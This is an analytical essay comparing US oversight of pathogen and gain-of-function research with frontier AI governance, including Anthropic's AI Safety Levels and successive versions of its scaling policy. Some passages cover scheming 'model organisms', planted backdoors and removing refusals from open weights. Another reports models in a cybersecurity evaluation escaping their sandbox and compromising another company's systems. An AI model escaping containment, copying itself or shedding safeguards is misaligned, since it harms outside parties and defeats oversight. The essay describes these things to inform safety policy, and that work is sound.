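# Lessons from pathogen research oversight for governing frontier AI research

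## How pathogen research is overseen and how frontier AI is built

Laws, grant conditions, technical guidance and professional custom govern laboratory research on pathogens, the organisms that cause disease. Much of the American system goes back to guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, introduced nearly fifty years ago for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them, has no oversight tradition that old, so developers and officials have borrowed from biology. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels. Some proposals would have reviewers examine the training of a new model before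 it begins, much as funders examine a risky experiment. Whether these borrowings make sense depends on how each field works.

### Why scientists enhance pathogens, and what can go wrong

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and only a small part of it raises pandemic concerns. Scientists do that part because viruses also change naturally. The standard example in the US Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* (2026) is H5N1 avian influenza. In 1997 a natural mutation let the virus pass directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong, and the authorities stopped the outbreak by emptying every poultry market and chicken farm. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) puts the estimated fatality rate among people who caught H5N1 in the early 2000s at about 60%, but the virus did not spread easily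 from person to person. To learn whether it could acquire that ability, researchers in two studies published in 2012 altered H5N1 until it spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. The mutations they found could also arise in nature, so laboratories tracking wild strains can look out for them.

Specialists disagree about how much such work is worth. Of eight whom GAO interviewed, seven agreed that it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances merely incremental. They split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as helping. Defenders credit an experiment when it adds to the knowledge that vaccine developers later draw on. Sceptics credit it only if it leads directly to an approved product, and they add that nobody knows whether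 a mutation found in the laboratory will ever appear outside it. Critics also argue that work with weakened strains, computer modelling and vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses could replace such work. Proponents reply that only an experiment on the virus itself can prove that a wild strain could become pandemic.

A laboratory worker may catch an altered virus and carry it home, or a thief may take a sample. Sometimes the published method is enough for someone to make the virus without a sample. In 2001 researchers made a strain of mousepox that defeated both vaccines and existing immunity, and people worried that someone could apply the same technique to smallpox. Biologists use the term "dual-use research of concern" for legitimate work whose results others could readily misapply to cause serious harm.

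Protective measures in pathogen research fall into two categories, biosafety and biosecurity. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the use of practices, controls and containment infrastructure to reduce unintentional exposure and release. Containment means the barriers, from gloves and sealed cabinets to filtered air, that keep an organism inside the laboratory. The policy defines biosecurity as the protection and control of dangerous agents, and of important information about them, against theft, misuse and intentional release. The inclusion of information matters for any comparison with AI, because almost everything of value in AI is information.

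None of the literature that GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitively resulted from enhancement research. The origin of COVID-19 is the contested case. One of the eight specialists blamed gain-of-function research "beyond a reasonable doubt", another thought a laboratory accident possible alongside natural spillover, and the members of a House subcommittee divided along party lines in 2024. The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, since reporting duties differ between institutions and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, no single repository collects the incident reports.

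### The layers of US oversight

No single statute or agency covers all of this work. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed thinking of governance as an ecosystem in which different actors can intervene when a project is planned, funded, carried out, published and turned into a product. A university virologist who wants to alter an influenza virus is subject to most of the following layers of oversight.

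The basic reference is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual from NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It describes four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4), each adding practices, equipment and building features to the one below. The institution and the lead scientist choose the level for each project together.

The NIH Guidelines set containment and safety practices for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. An institution that accepts NIH money for such work must apply them to all of it, including projects that NIH does not fund. In August 2026 NIH proposed a successor that would also cover unmodified human pathogens, toxins and prions, which the Guidelines leave out, according to NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026). The agency is taking comments until 19 October (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026), and the existing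 Guidelines apply until NIH finishes this process.

Committees inside the institution do much of the daily oversight. An institutional biosafety committee reviews the containment plan before an experiment covered by the Guidelines begins. A second committee, the institutional review entity, assesses dual-use risks and works out with the scientist how to reduce them. The lead scientist first judges whether a project needs this second review, so the system relies on researchers to classify their own work correctly.

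Federal regulators list certain pathogens and toxins as "select agents" because they could severely threaten public, animal or plant health. Anyone who holds one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and file plans for safety, security and incidents. In 2023 the programme had 226 registered entities and 8,599 registered people, few enough for regulators to identify and locate each one.

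The most recent layer of oversight is federal review before funding. From 2017, a procedure called P3CO required department-level review of proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. The July 2026 policy replaced P3CO, barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and assigned proposals that might fall into that category to a new outside body.

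Journals are the last stage of oversight, and leading ones endorsed dual-use review of manuscripts in 2003. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization told the 2018 workshop that publication is the last chance to catch a problem, and that if a problem surfaces only then, everyone earlier in the process has missed it. Other participants noted that scientists increasingly post papers online before any editor has read them.

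What gives each layer its force varies a great deal:

| Layer | What makes it bind | A private laboratory without federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety manual | Advice, which some agencies turn into a grant condition | May follow it voluntarily |
| NIH Guidelines | Condition of NIH funding | Outside |
| Institutional committees | Conditions of federal funding | May set them up voluntarily |
| Select agent rules | Statute, with civil penalties | Inside, if it holds a listed agent |
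| Review before funding | The agency's power to refuse the money | Outside |
| Journal review | Editors' own policies | Inside only if it submits a paper |

Only the select agent rules are legally binding regardless of who funds the research, which leaves a sizable gap. A 2023 study by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which the Congressional Research Service cites, estimated that the private sector performs about a quarter of the human pathogen research in the United States. When a participant raised this at the 2018 workshop, others answered that many companies had taken voluntary measures. That may well be true, but companies can drop voluntary measures whenever they choose.

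The layers also differ in where they place the burden of proof. Charo described a spectrum of policies. At one end, regulators presume a technology is safe until they see a specific sign of hazard. At the other, they presume it is dangerous until someone demonstrates that it is safe. In between, reviewers judge each case without presuming either. P3CO belonged in the middle. The 2026 ban is close to the strict end for the research it names, while looser presumptions still apply to most other laboratory work.

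### How companies make and release a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a very large collection of numbers with random values. Software feeds it text in small fragments called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software compares this prediction with the token that followed, then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this procedure for weeks or months over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model to imitate examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A training run is any computation that produces or changes a model in this way. The model weights are the numbers that remain at the end.

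AI developers train a model to be more capable in general, rather than writing particular skills into its weights by hand, and then test it to find out what it can do. They can forecast quite well how much a larger training run will improve the model's average prediction, but they are much worse at forecasting which new abilities will come with it. A virologist, by contrast, usually begins with a known strain and a particular trait in mind. The difference is one of degree, since experiments can make a virus more transmissible even when nobody designed them to.

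Developers start testing a model during training, on saved intermediate copies, and continue after training ends. They give the model exam questions and simulated hacking tasks, and hire people to try to get past its refusals. If the model is meant to work as an AI agent, taking actions with software tools, testers usually place it in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from outside systems. A poor result is only weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because it may perform better later with better instructions or tools.

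Companies commonly use a new model internally before releasing it to the public. Staff use it to write code and run experiments, some of which go into building the next model. A review just before public release can therefore come after the company has been using the model on its own systems for weeks.

Release, or deployment, takes two main forms. A company can host the model, keeping the weights on servers it controls while customers send requests over the internet. It can then monitor use, block certain requests or withdraw the model. Alternatively, a developer can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall the copies, and people who have them can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

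Investors, large technology companies and paying customers provide most of the money for frontier AI development. Governments buy access to the models, but no leading developer depends on a research grant to train one. The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on pathogen research applies once someone proposes to create or modify an actual biological agent. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including model development, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

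The main thing that can leak from an AI developer is a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief still needs expensive chips to run it, and the file does not multiply by itself as a virus does in a host. But it is easy to copy exactly, and the theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original. Training methods can also leak through publications or departing employees, much as a laboratory protocol can. An AI agent can do damage on outside computers even if its weights never leave the building. Containment in AI therefore requires different tools for securing the weights and for limiting what agents can do.

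### When an oversight device transfers

An oversight mechanism from pathogen research will work for AI only if the conditions it depends on also hold for AI. Grant conditions bind a university because it needs federal money every year and can lose it by breaking the rules. A company that trains models on investors' money has no such grant to lose, so the same conditions would not bind it unless they were tied to something else it needs. The select agent list works for organisms that regulators can name in advance and that are kept in registered laboratories. Whether anyone can name a dangerous model in advance, or track every copy of it, is a factual question, and the answer may differ between hosted and open-weight models.

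The test depends on the device having worked in the first place, and for some parts of the American system there is little evidence that it did. A device can also stop being useful in biology for reasons that have no bearing on AI.

The test covers both past performance in laboratories and present conditions in AI, so no single kind of evidence can settle it. The text of a rule shows what people must do, but not whether they do it. Auditors can check, but only where they have access, and they find missing paperwork more easily than averted accidents. Companies choose what to disclose. Incident records include only the failures that somebody noticed and reported, and risk calculations often rest on inputs that analysts had to guess. For that reason, some researchers doubt that a risk-benefit assessment of gain-of-function work can ever be reliable. Others reply that engineers in other fields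 routinely make such assessments with incomplete data. There are few episodes of self-restraint, and each had its own circumstances. Published arguments help identify which conditions to look for, but checking whether those conditions hold takes technical and economic data, such as the cost of repeating an experiment or a training run. In AI, such figures go out of date quickly.

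## Arguments for and against treating frontier AI as dual-use research

Biologists label a small part of their work "dual-use research of concern," and that work receives extra review. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes extending the label to research on large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code. If the proposal is right, there is at least a case for applying much of pathogen oversight to that research too.

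### The definition, clause by clause

Grinbaum and Adomaitis take their definition of dual-use research from the US National Research Council's 2004 Fink report. It covers research that, given current knowledge, could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly divert, or that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rightly see nothing in this wording that confines it to living things, but a language model fits some clauses much better than others.

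Model weights, code and published methods all qualify as "knowledge, products or technologies" under the definition of dual-use research. A model that can break into computer systems also plainly bears on national security, which is on the definition's list of threats.

"Could reasonably lead to" is harder to apply, because AI developers often discover abilities they did not foresee, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out. Grinbaum and Adomaitis treat such surprises as a reason to apply the dual-use label. The surprises are also a reason to doubt that the label will work, because a test of reasonable foresight cannot identify a hazard that nobody foresaw. A defender could reply that developers do foresee that each larger model will probably be better at hacking and biology, but then every frontier training run would meet the clause.

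Whether anyone can "directly divert" a model depends on the use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that the risk in biology depends on the user's skill, intent and access to materials as well as on the model. It cites a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Diversion therefore looks fairly direct for computer-based work and much less direct for laboratory work, at least with the models tested. The clause is easier to meet for computer intrusion, because an AI agent can carry out the attack itself.

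A general-purpose model also has no single purpose whose benefit a reviewer could weigh against the risk. A virologist's application states what the experiment is for, so the committee can make that comparison. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that developers do not design these models for one purpose and that the benefits are hard to quantify, whereas an established analysis lists 21 types of harm.

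In 2007 a federal advisory board on biosecurity set out seven kinds of experiment that should attract the label. Grinbaum and Adomaitis reworded each for AI:

| What the experiment does to a pathogen | Grinbaum and Adomaitis's version for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes its effects more harmful | Models produce disinformation and deepfakes, and strengthen cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or vaccination | Models outpace watermarks, fact-checking and other countermeasures |
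| Adds resistance to treatment or helps it evade detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways |
| Makes it more stable or easier to spread | Models disguise malicious code and write faster than people can check |
| Changes which hosts it can infect | Low cost widens the range of people who can misuse models |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | Societies come to depend on what models produce |
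| Creates a new pathogen or restores an extinct one | Models acquire abilities that bring new kinds of harm |

Several of the AI categories describe something different from the biological categories they are adapted from. Host range concerns who can become a victim, but its AI version concerns who can become an attacker. Dependence on AI is a condition of society that no particular project causes. The biological categories describe what one experiment does, so a committee can use them to distinguish between experiments. The AI versions describe the technology as a whole, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis accordingly conclude that research on generative AI in general qualifies as dual-use research. A classification that broad doesn't help a reviewer decide what to examine first.

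Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want to prohibit the research, and they defend the dual-use label partly for its symbolic and political value. That argument was stronger in 2023 than in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were themselves calling for guardrails, as Honigsbaum (2026) recounts in *Regulate or die!*. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also acknowledge the label's poor record in biology, where guidelines asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage, which working biologists could do little with.

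The definition would remain more useful if its target were narrower. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions instead of whole fields of science. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* offers a rule of thumb that does not depend on purpose. Under this rule, a model is treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it does not behave as intended.

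Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling the data that go into biological AI models. They sort pathogen data into five tiers and leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. The top tier covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. The dual-use definition works better here because a dataset has known contents. There is some evidence that those contents affect what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. But Chan and colleagues report that other researchers restored a modest ability by training it further on data from 110 human-infecting viruses, so leaving data out of one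 model achieves little if anyone can put them back.

### Is dangerous-capability testing a form of gain-of-function research?

Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses and undiscovered abilities. In *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, a 2024 course project, Roberts observes that it resembles gain-of-function research, which governments regulate heavily, yet it receives little but encouragement.

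Much of the difference in oversight between pathogen experiments and AI capability tests is probably justified. Testing a finished model does not add to its abilities, which are already in the weights. Cancelling a test would leave any dangerous ability in place and only prevent people from learning about it. The researchers who made H5N1 spread between ferrets, however, created a strain that their laboratories would not otherwise have held, so cancelling their experiment would have prevented a hazard.

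The comparison fits better when testers change the model. Some train it further on hacking or biology tasks to see how close it is to a dangerous level of ability, and this training can give it an ability it did not have. Others deliberately produce misbehaving models. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether models might feign good behaviour during training to gain power, calls this research on "model organisms". Experimenters first establish that a model is capable of some bad behaviour, then induce that behaviour in special circumstances, and then move towards more realistic settings with less coaching.

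*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares models with deliberately planted faults to laboratory mice with induced diseases. Researchers might plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour, and check whether a safety method detects it. This comparison is more reassuring than the one to an enhanced virus, because a mouse with an induced tumour endangers nobody outside its cage. Which comparison fits depends on what the altered model could do if it escaped. A small model with a planted fault is much like the mouse, but a frontier model with the same fault is closer to the virus if it can also break into computer systems and has a route to the internet.

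Even ordinary testing can do harm if the test environment fails. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the case to distinguish whether a model behaves as its developers intended from what it can do or help someone do. A model that behaves as intended can still be dangerous because of its capabilities.

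AI safety research may also carry a publication risk that virology does not. Models are trained on public text, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of misbehaving AI can cause models to misbehave. In one of the study's test questions, a model must decide whether to tell a safety team its ideas for building more effectively misaligned models. The preferred answer is to share them, but the researchers list the question among the borderline ones, where the other answer was arguably as good.

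The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers company red teaming useful but not standardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure. It also notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime requiring review before deployment. These are reasons for outside review, but waiting for approval before each test would leave possible hazards undiscovered for longer. Less established research teams would suffer most, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn of dual-use rules in general. Review seems sensible for work that trains a dangerous ability into a model or removes its safeguards, and for tests of highly capable AI agents that could reach outside systems. Ordinary questioning of models could go ahead without review.

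### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security, arguing that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming that what holds for software flaws holds for AI research.

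Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication gives little to attackers who would have discovered the same thing themselves or who cannot use it, so attackers in a middle band of ability gain the most. The same two factors affect how much defenders gain, but their benefit also depends on how many people will work on a remedy, whether one exists, and how difficult it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same result, and say a researcher should instead ask what decision the whole field ought to adopt.

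Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well have discovered the flaw before it was published. By contrast, some viruses, such as Shevlane and Dafoe's example of HIV, have no vaccine. Publishing how to make such a virus helps attackers immediately and gives defenders very little to work with. If an effective treatment could arrive reasonably soon, publishing may do more good than harm.

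Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI resembles software less than AI researchers had assumed. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which a software patch cannot fix. Automated detection is of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

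They wrote when the main worry was fake text and speech. Current models complicate the answer because they can find flaws in software, which people can patch, but can also help with a pathogen, against which defences are much weaker. By their reasoning, publication could help defenders with one of a model's abilities and attackers with another. A developer who releases the weights openly can't choose between them, because the release includes all the model's abilities.

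The balance of risks and benefits also depends on what the developer publishes. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train a model, code is most useful to people with less skill, and a new scientific insight is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Timing can also change the balance. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their proposed data restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly then brings large public health benefits.

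### The case for a neutral arbiter

The history of pathogen policy suggests that the body funding the research should not make these judgements. NIH both funded gain-of-function experiments and helped to oversee them. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes a bill in Congress to remove NIH's authority to fund such research. It also reports complaints that leading government scientists had secretly intervened in the debate over the origin of COVID-19. Whether or not those complaints were fair, NIH was badly placed to answer them because it had a stake in the research.

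Opponents of the research are poor judges of it too. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, the virologists who had argued hardest for their work were completely sidelined once the Trump administration prepared to ban it. The Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) instead proposes an independent federal agency, modelled on those for air travel, finance, chemical production and nuclear power. It criticises the existing rules for leaving major gaps in some areas and imposing too much in others.

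In AI the conflict of interest is greater, since one company often pays for the model, builds it, judges whether it is safe and profits from its release. Companies have also begun to make decisions about biology research. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases that Anthropic made public, in which people hid what country they were in and asked Claude to help enhance a pathogen or toxin. Kristian Andersen, a virologist whom Honigsbaum quotes, called some of the examples basic research. He objected that such a company can decide for itself whether the work is dangerous and "just shut it down". Critics made much the same complaint about NIH.

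*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) suggests an international oversight organisation of AI researchers, policymakers, ethicists and security experts, with power to require approval before high-risk AI research begins. The paper compares this to the review boards of biomedical research. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so such a body might have to choose between expertise and independence from those companies. Unless it funded the research and could withhold money, it would also need legal power to stop a project, or companies could ignore it.

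### What an analogy can establish

The argument for an arbiter in biology already relies on an analogy with aviation and nuclear power, so applying it to AI adds a second analogy. Writers also draw opposite conclusions from nuclear history. Shevlane and Dafoe use uranium enrichment as an example of knowledge that helps attackers far more than defenders, which favours secrecy. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the post-war nuclear controls as a warning, because they cut off legitimate research and may have hastened the arms race. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think the nuclear parallel is weaker than the biological one, because uranium and plutonium are rare and closely monitored.

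Writers also use the gain-of-function comparison for different purposes. *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, uses it to argue for mandatory reporting of AI incidents but rejects anything as extreme as the federal funding ban. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a virologist retells recent AI incidents as a string of virus leaks to mock an industry that lectures her own heavily regulated field about safety. Both pieces are effective rhetoric, but neither contains evidence that any particular form of oversight reduces accidents.

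Bloomfield and colleagues borrow from biosafety more carefully. They named their data tiers after biosafety levels but say that the two systems are otherwise unrelated, and they present the tiers as hypotheses to test. They say the tiers will need revision if models can learn dangerous skills from sequence data alone, without laboratory measurements of what each sequence does. The case for a neutral arbiter can also be stated as a testable hypothesis. If funders are too lenient with work they pay for, independent reviewers who see the same proposals should stop or change some that the funders approved. If the two groups reach the same decisions, independent review would still have value for public trust, but it would be hard to claim that it made the research safer.

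## Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels compared

Biosafety levels began as a way to stop laboratory workers from catching the diseases they studied. In 1974 CDC published a classification that grouped disease-causing organisms by hazard and matched the more dangerous groups to stricter containment. NIH's first Guidelines, in 1976, set out four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, for recombinant DNA experiments. The two agencies combined these ideas in 1984 in the first edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the manual that still defines BSL-1 to BSL-4. When Anthropic borrowed the idea for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023, biologists had been using and revising biosafety levels for almost forty years.

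### How a laboratory assigns a level

A biosafety level describes a way of working, so the same organism can need different levels in different experiments, and the term "BSL-4 virus" is imprecise. To choose a level, the lead scientist first assesses the organism's hazard by considering how it infects people, how small a dose can cause infection, how severe the disease is, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The NIH Guidelines sort organisms into four risk groups by similar criteria.

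The scientist then considers the procedure. Growing a pathogen in large volumes or spinning it in a centrifuge can produce aerosols, droplets small enough to hang in the air and be inhaled. Running a routine test on a blood sample is much safer. Laboratories therefore handle blood samples containing HIV at BSL-2 but use BSL-3 to grow the virus on an industrial scale.

The organism and the procedure together suggest a level, and the scientist can add precautions to it. A biosafety specialist and, usually, the institutional biosafety committee review the choice. The institution also checks that the staff are competent and the equipment works, and it repeats the assessment from time to time. These are typical organisms and protections at each level:

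| Level | Kind of organism | Example | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Does not usually cause disease in healthy adults | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no food or drink, work on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Causes disease, with a moderate hazard to staff | Hepatitis B virus | Specific training, limited access, ventilated cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
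| BSL-3 | Can cause serious or lethal disease if inhaled | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which causes tuberculosis | All open handling inside cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward |
| BSL-4 | Often kills, usually with no vaccine or treatment | Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola | Air-supplied suits or fully sealed cabinets, a shower on leaving, an isolated zone with filtered exhaust |

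Under the manual, if an unfamiliar organism closely resembles one that needs BSL-4, the laboratory handles it at BSL-4 until scientists have enough data to choose another level. This cautious default is practical because BSL-4 laboratories already exist and engineers know how to build more.

The 2020 edition of the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* moved away from the four biosafety levels, partly because laboratories were choosing a level directly from an organism's risk group and neglecting the procedure being performed. It instead describes core requirements for all laboratories, heightened controls for riskier work, and maximum containment for the most dangerous work.

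The American manual is advisory, so a biosafety level becomes binding when a grant condition or a regulation refers to it. For example, laboratories that hold select agents must have a biosafety plan that suits the organism and its intended use, and they should consult the manual when writing the plan. Federal inspectors can hold them to that plan.

### What Anthropic borrowed in 2023

Anthropic (2023) set out its AI Safety Levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each level required the company to have certain protections if a model had certain dangerous abilities. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that year, Anthropic justified such rules by asking readers to imagine a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

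ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Anthropic's own Claude 2, which could give some information about biological weapons but too unreliably to be much use. A model reached ASL-3 if it either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or completed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Testers had to consider what the model could do if someone spent up to 1% of its original training cost on further training and better tools, since a thief might well spend that much.

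The policy paired each level with two sets of protections. Containment measures applied to any company that held the model's weights, and deployment measures applied once people used the model. Anthropic noted that "ASL-3", like "BSL-3", referred mainly to the protections, although people also used "ASL-3" as shorthand for a model that needed them.

A model's AI Safety Level could fall if defences improved, much as a vaccine reduces the hazard of a virus. But a company could not lower its model's level merely because competitors had released equally dangerous models, just as one laboratory's careless handling of tuberculosis does not make it safer for another laboratory to do the same.

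The two systems are less alike in purpose. Biosafety levels mainly prevent accidents, whereas most of the ASL-3 measures were meant to stop people from stealing or misusing a model. In pathogen research, preventing theft and misuse is called biosecurity, so the closest counterpart to ASL-3 may be the security plan that holders of select agents must file, rather than BSL-3. Biosafety also has no equivalent of a deployment standard, because laboratories do not give the public access to the pathogens they study. Of the risks Anthropic listed in 2023, only a model escaping by itself during internal use resembled a laboratory leak.

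Anthropic identified one way in which the comparison failed, which was that the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels are for existing pathogens. It therefore specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left the higher levels for later. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to pause if its models became too capable for its safety measures.

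### Separate thresholds and standards, 2024–2025

Version 2.0, in October 2024, separated the question of what a model can do from the question of how to protect it. A capability threshold was now a stated level of model ability at which stronger safeguards fell due, and "ASL" referred only to the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divided those safeguards into a deployment standard, against misuse by customers and staff, and a security standard, against theft of the weights. A model could need a higher grade of one without the other:

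| If a model could... | Anthropic would require... |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and ASL-3 security |
| Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4 deployment and security, with details to follow |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that the model's goals do not pose an unacceptable risk |
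| Dramatically speed up the scaling of AI | At least ASL-4 security and a similar written case |

ASL-4 appears in half of the rows, but Anthropic had not yet written it. The self-copying tasks from 2023 no longer triggered ASL-3, because Anthropic had decided that a model with those abilities would not need ASL-3 safeguards. Cyberattacks had no threshold. Anthropic listed them among the abilities to keep investigating, because it did not yet know what the threshold or the safeguards should be.

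Under version 2.2, Anthropic would also act as though a model had passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. The manual treats unfamiliar organisms that resemble BSL-4 pathogens in much the same way.

The texts show how Anthropic designed these rules, but not how well it followed them. Some evidence of compliance comes from Anthropic's published review of its first year under the policy. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. In one subject area, the tests were not designed to leave the planned margin, a sixfold increase in scale, between a warning sign and real danger. Anthropic judged that none of this created more than minimal risk, and it relaxed several of the requirements. Written rules and practice can also differ in laboratories,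 where a manual may specify inward airflow even if the fans are not working.

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model had passed the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. The most visible new protections were classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a weapon.

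Anthropic had edited the policy twice in the two months before this. In March it dropped the commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below, saying that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in groups that match numbered levels. Eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. It reasoned that a weapons catastrophe was more likely to come from many users getting around the safeguards than from theft by one of a few capable employees.

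Both explanations are reasonable, but the two fields differ in who could make the changes. A university helps choose the biosafety level of its own experiments, so both fields involve some self-grading. However, CDC and NIH define BSL-3, and a university about to open a BSL-3 laboratory can't amend the definition. Anthropic wrote its own standard, decided when it applied and judged whether it had met it.

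### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the sequence of levels with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to an appendix on ASLs in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company still uses the term for protections already in place. For future models, it had found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, for instance that even a well-resourced group could not use the model to cause a catastrophe.

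Engineers call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is safe enough to go ahead. Safety cases can accommodate protections that nobody has invented yet, but they depend heavily on who judges them. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and recommends that outside bodies eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

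In an article published with the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for it. Models had come close to the thresholds, and no one could tell whether they had crossed them. Claude passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone were not strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

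The political climate was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but few people were persuaded when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one, and the federal government had turned towards economic growth and competitiveness. The company also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone, since protecting model weights from the most capable states would probably require government help. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

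The rewrite also changed which risk the policy was meant to control. Earlier versions were meant to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models at an acceptable level regardless of what anyone else did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, and that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. This argument has no equivalent in biosafety, because a laboratory that contains its pathogens reduces the chance of an outbreak even if a competitor is less careful. A company that holds back a model, however, may reduce the total risk very little if a similar model comes out a few weeks later.

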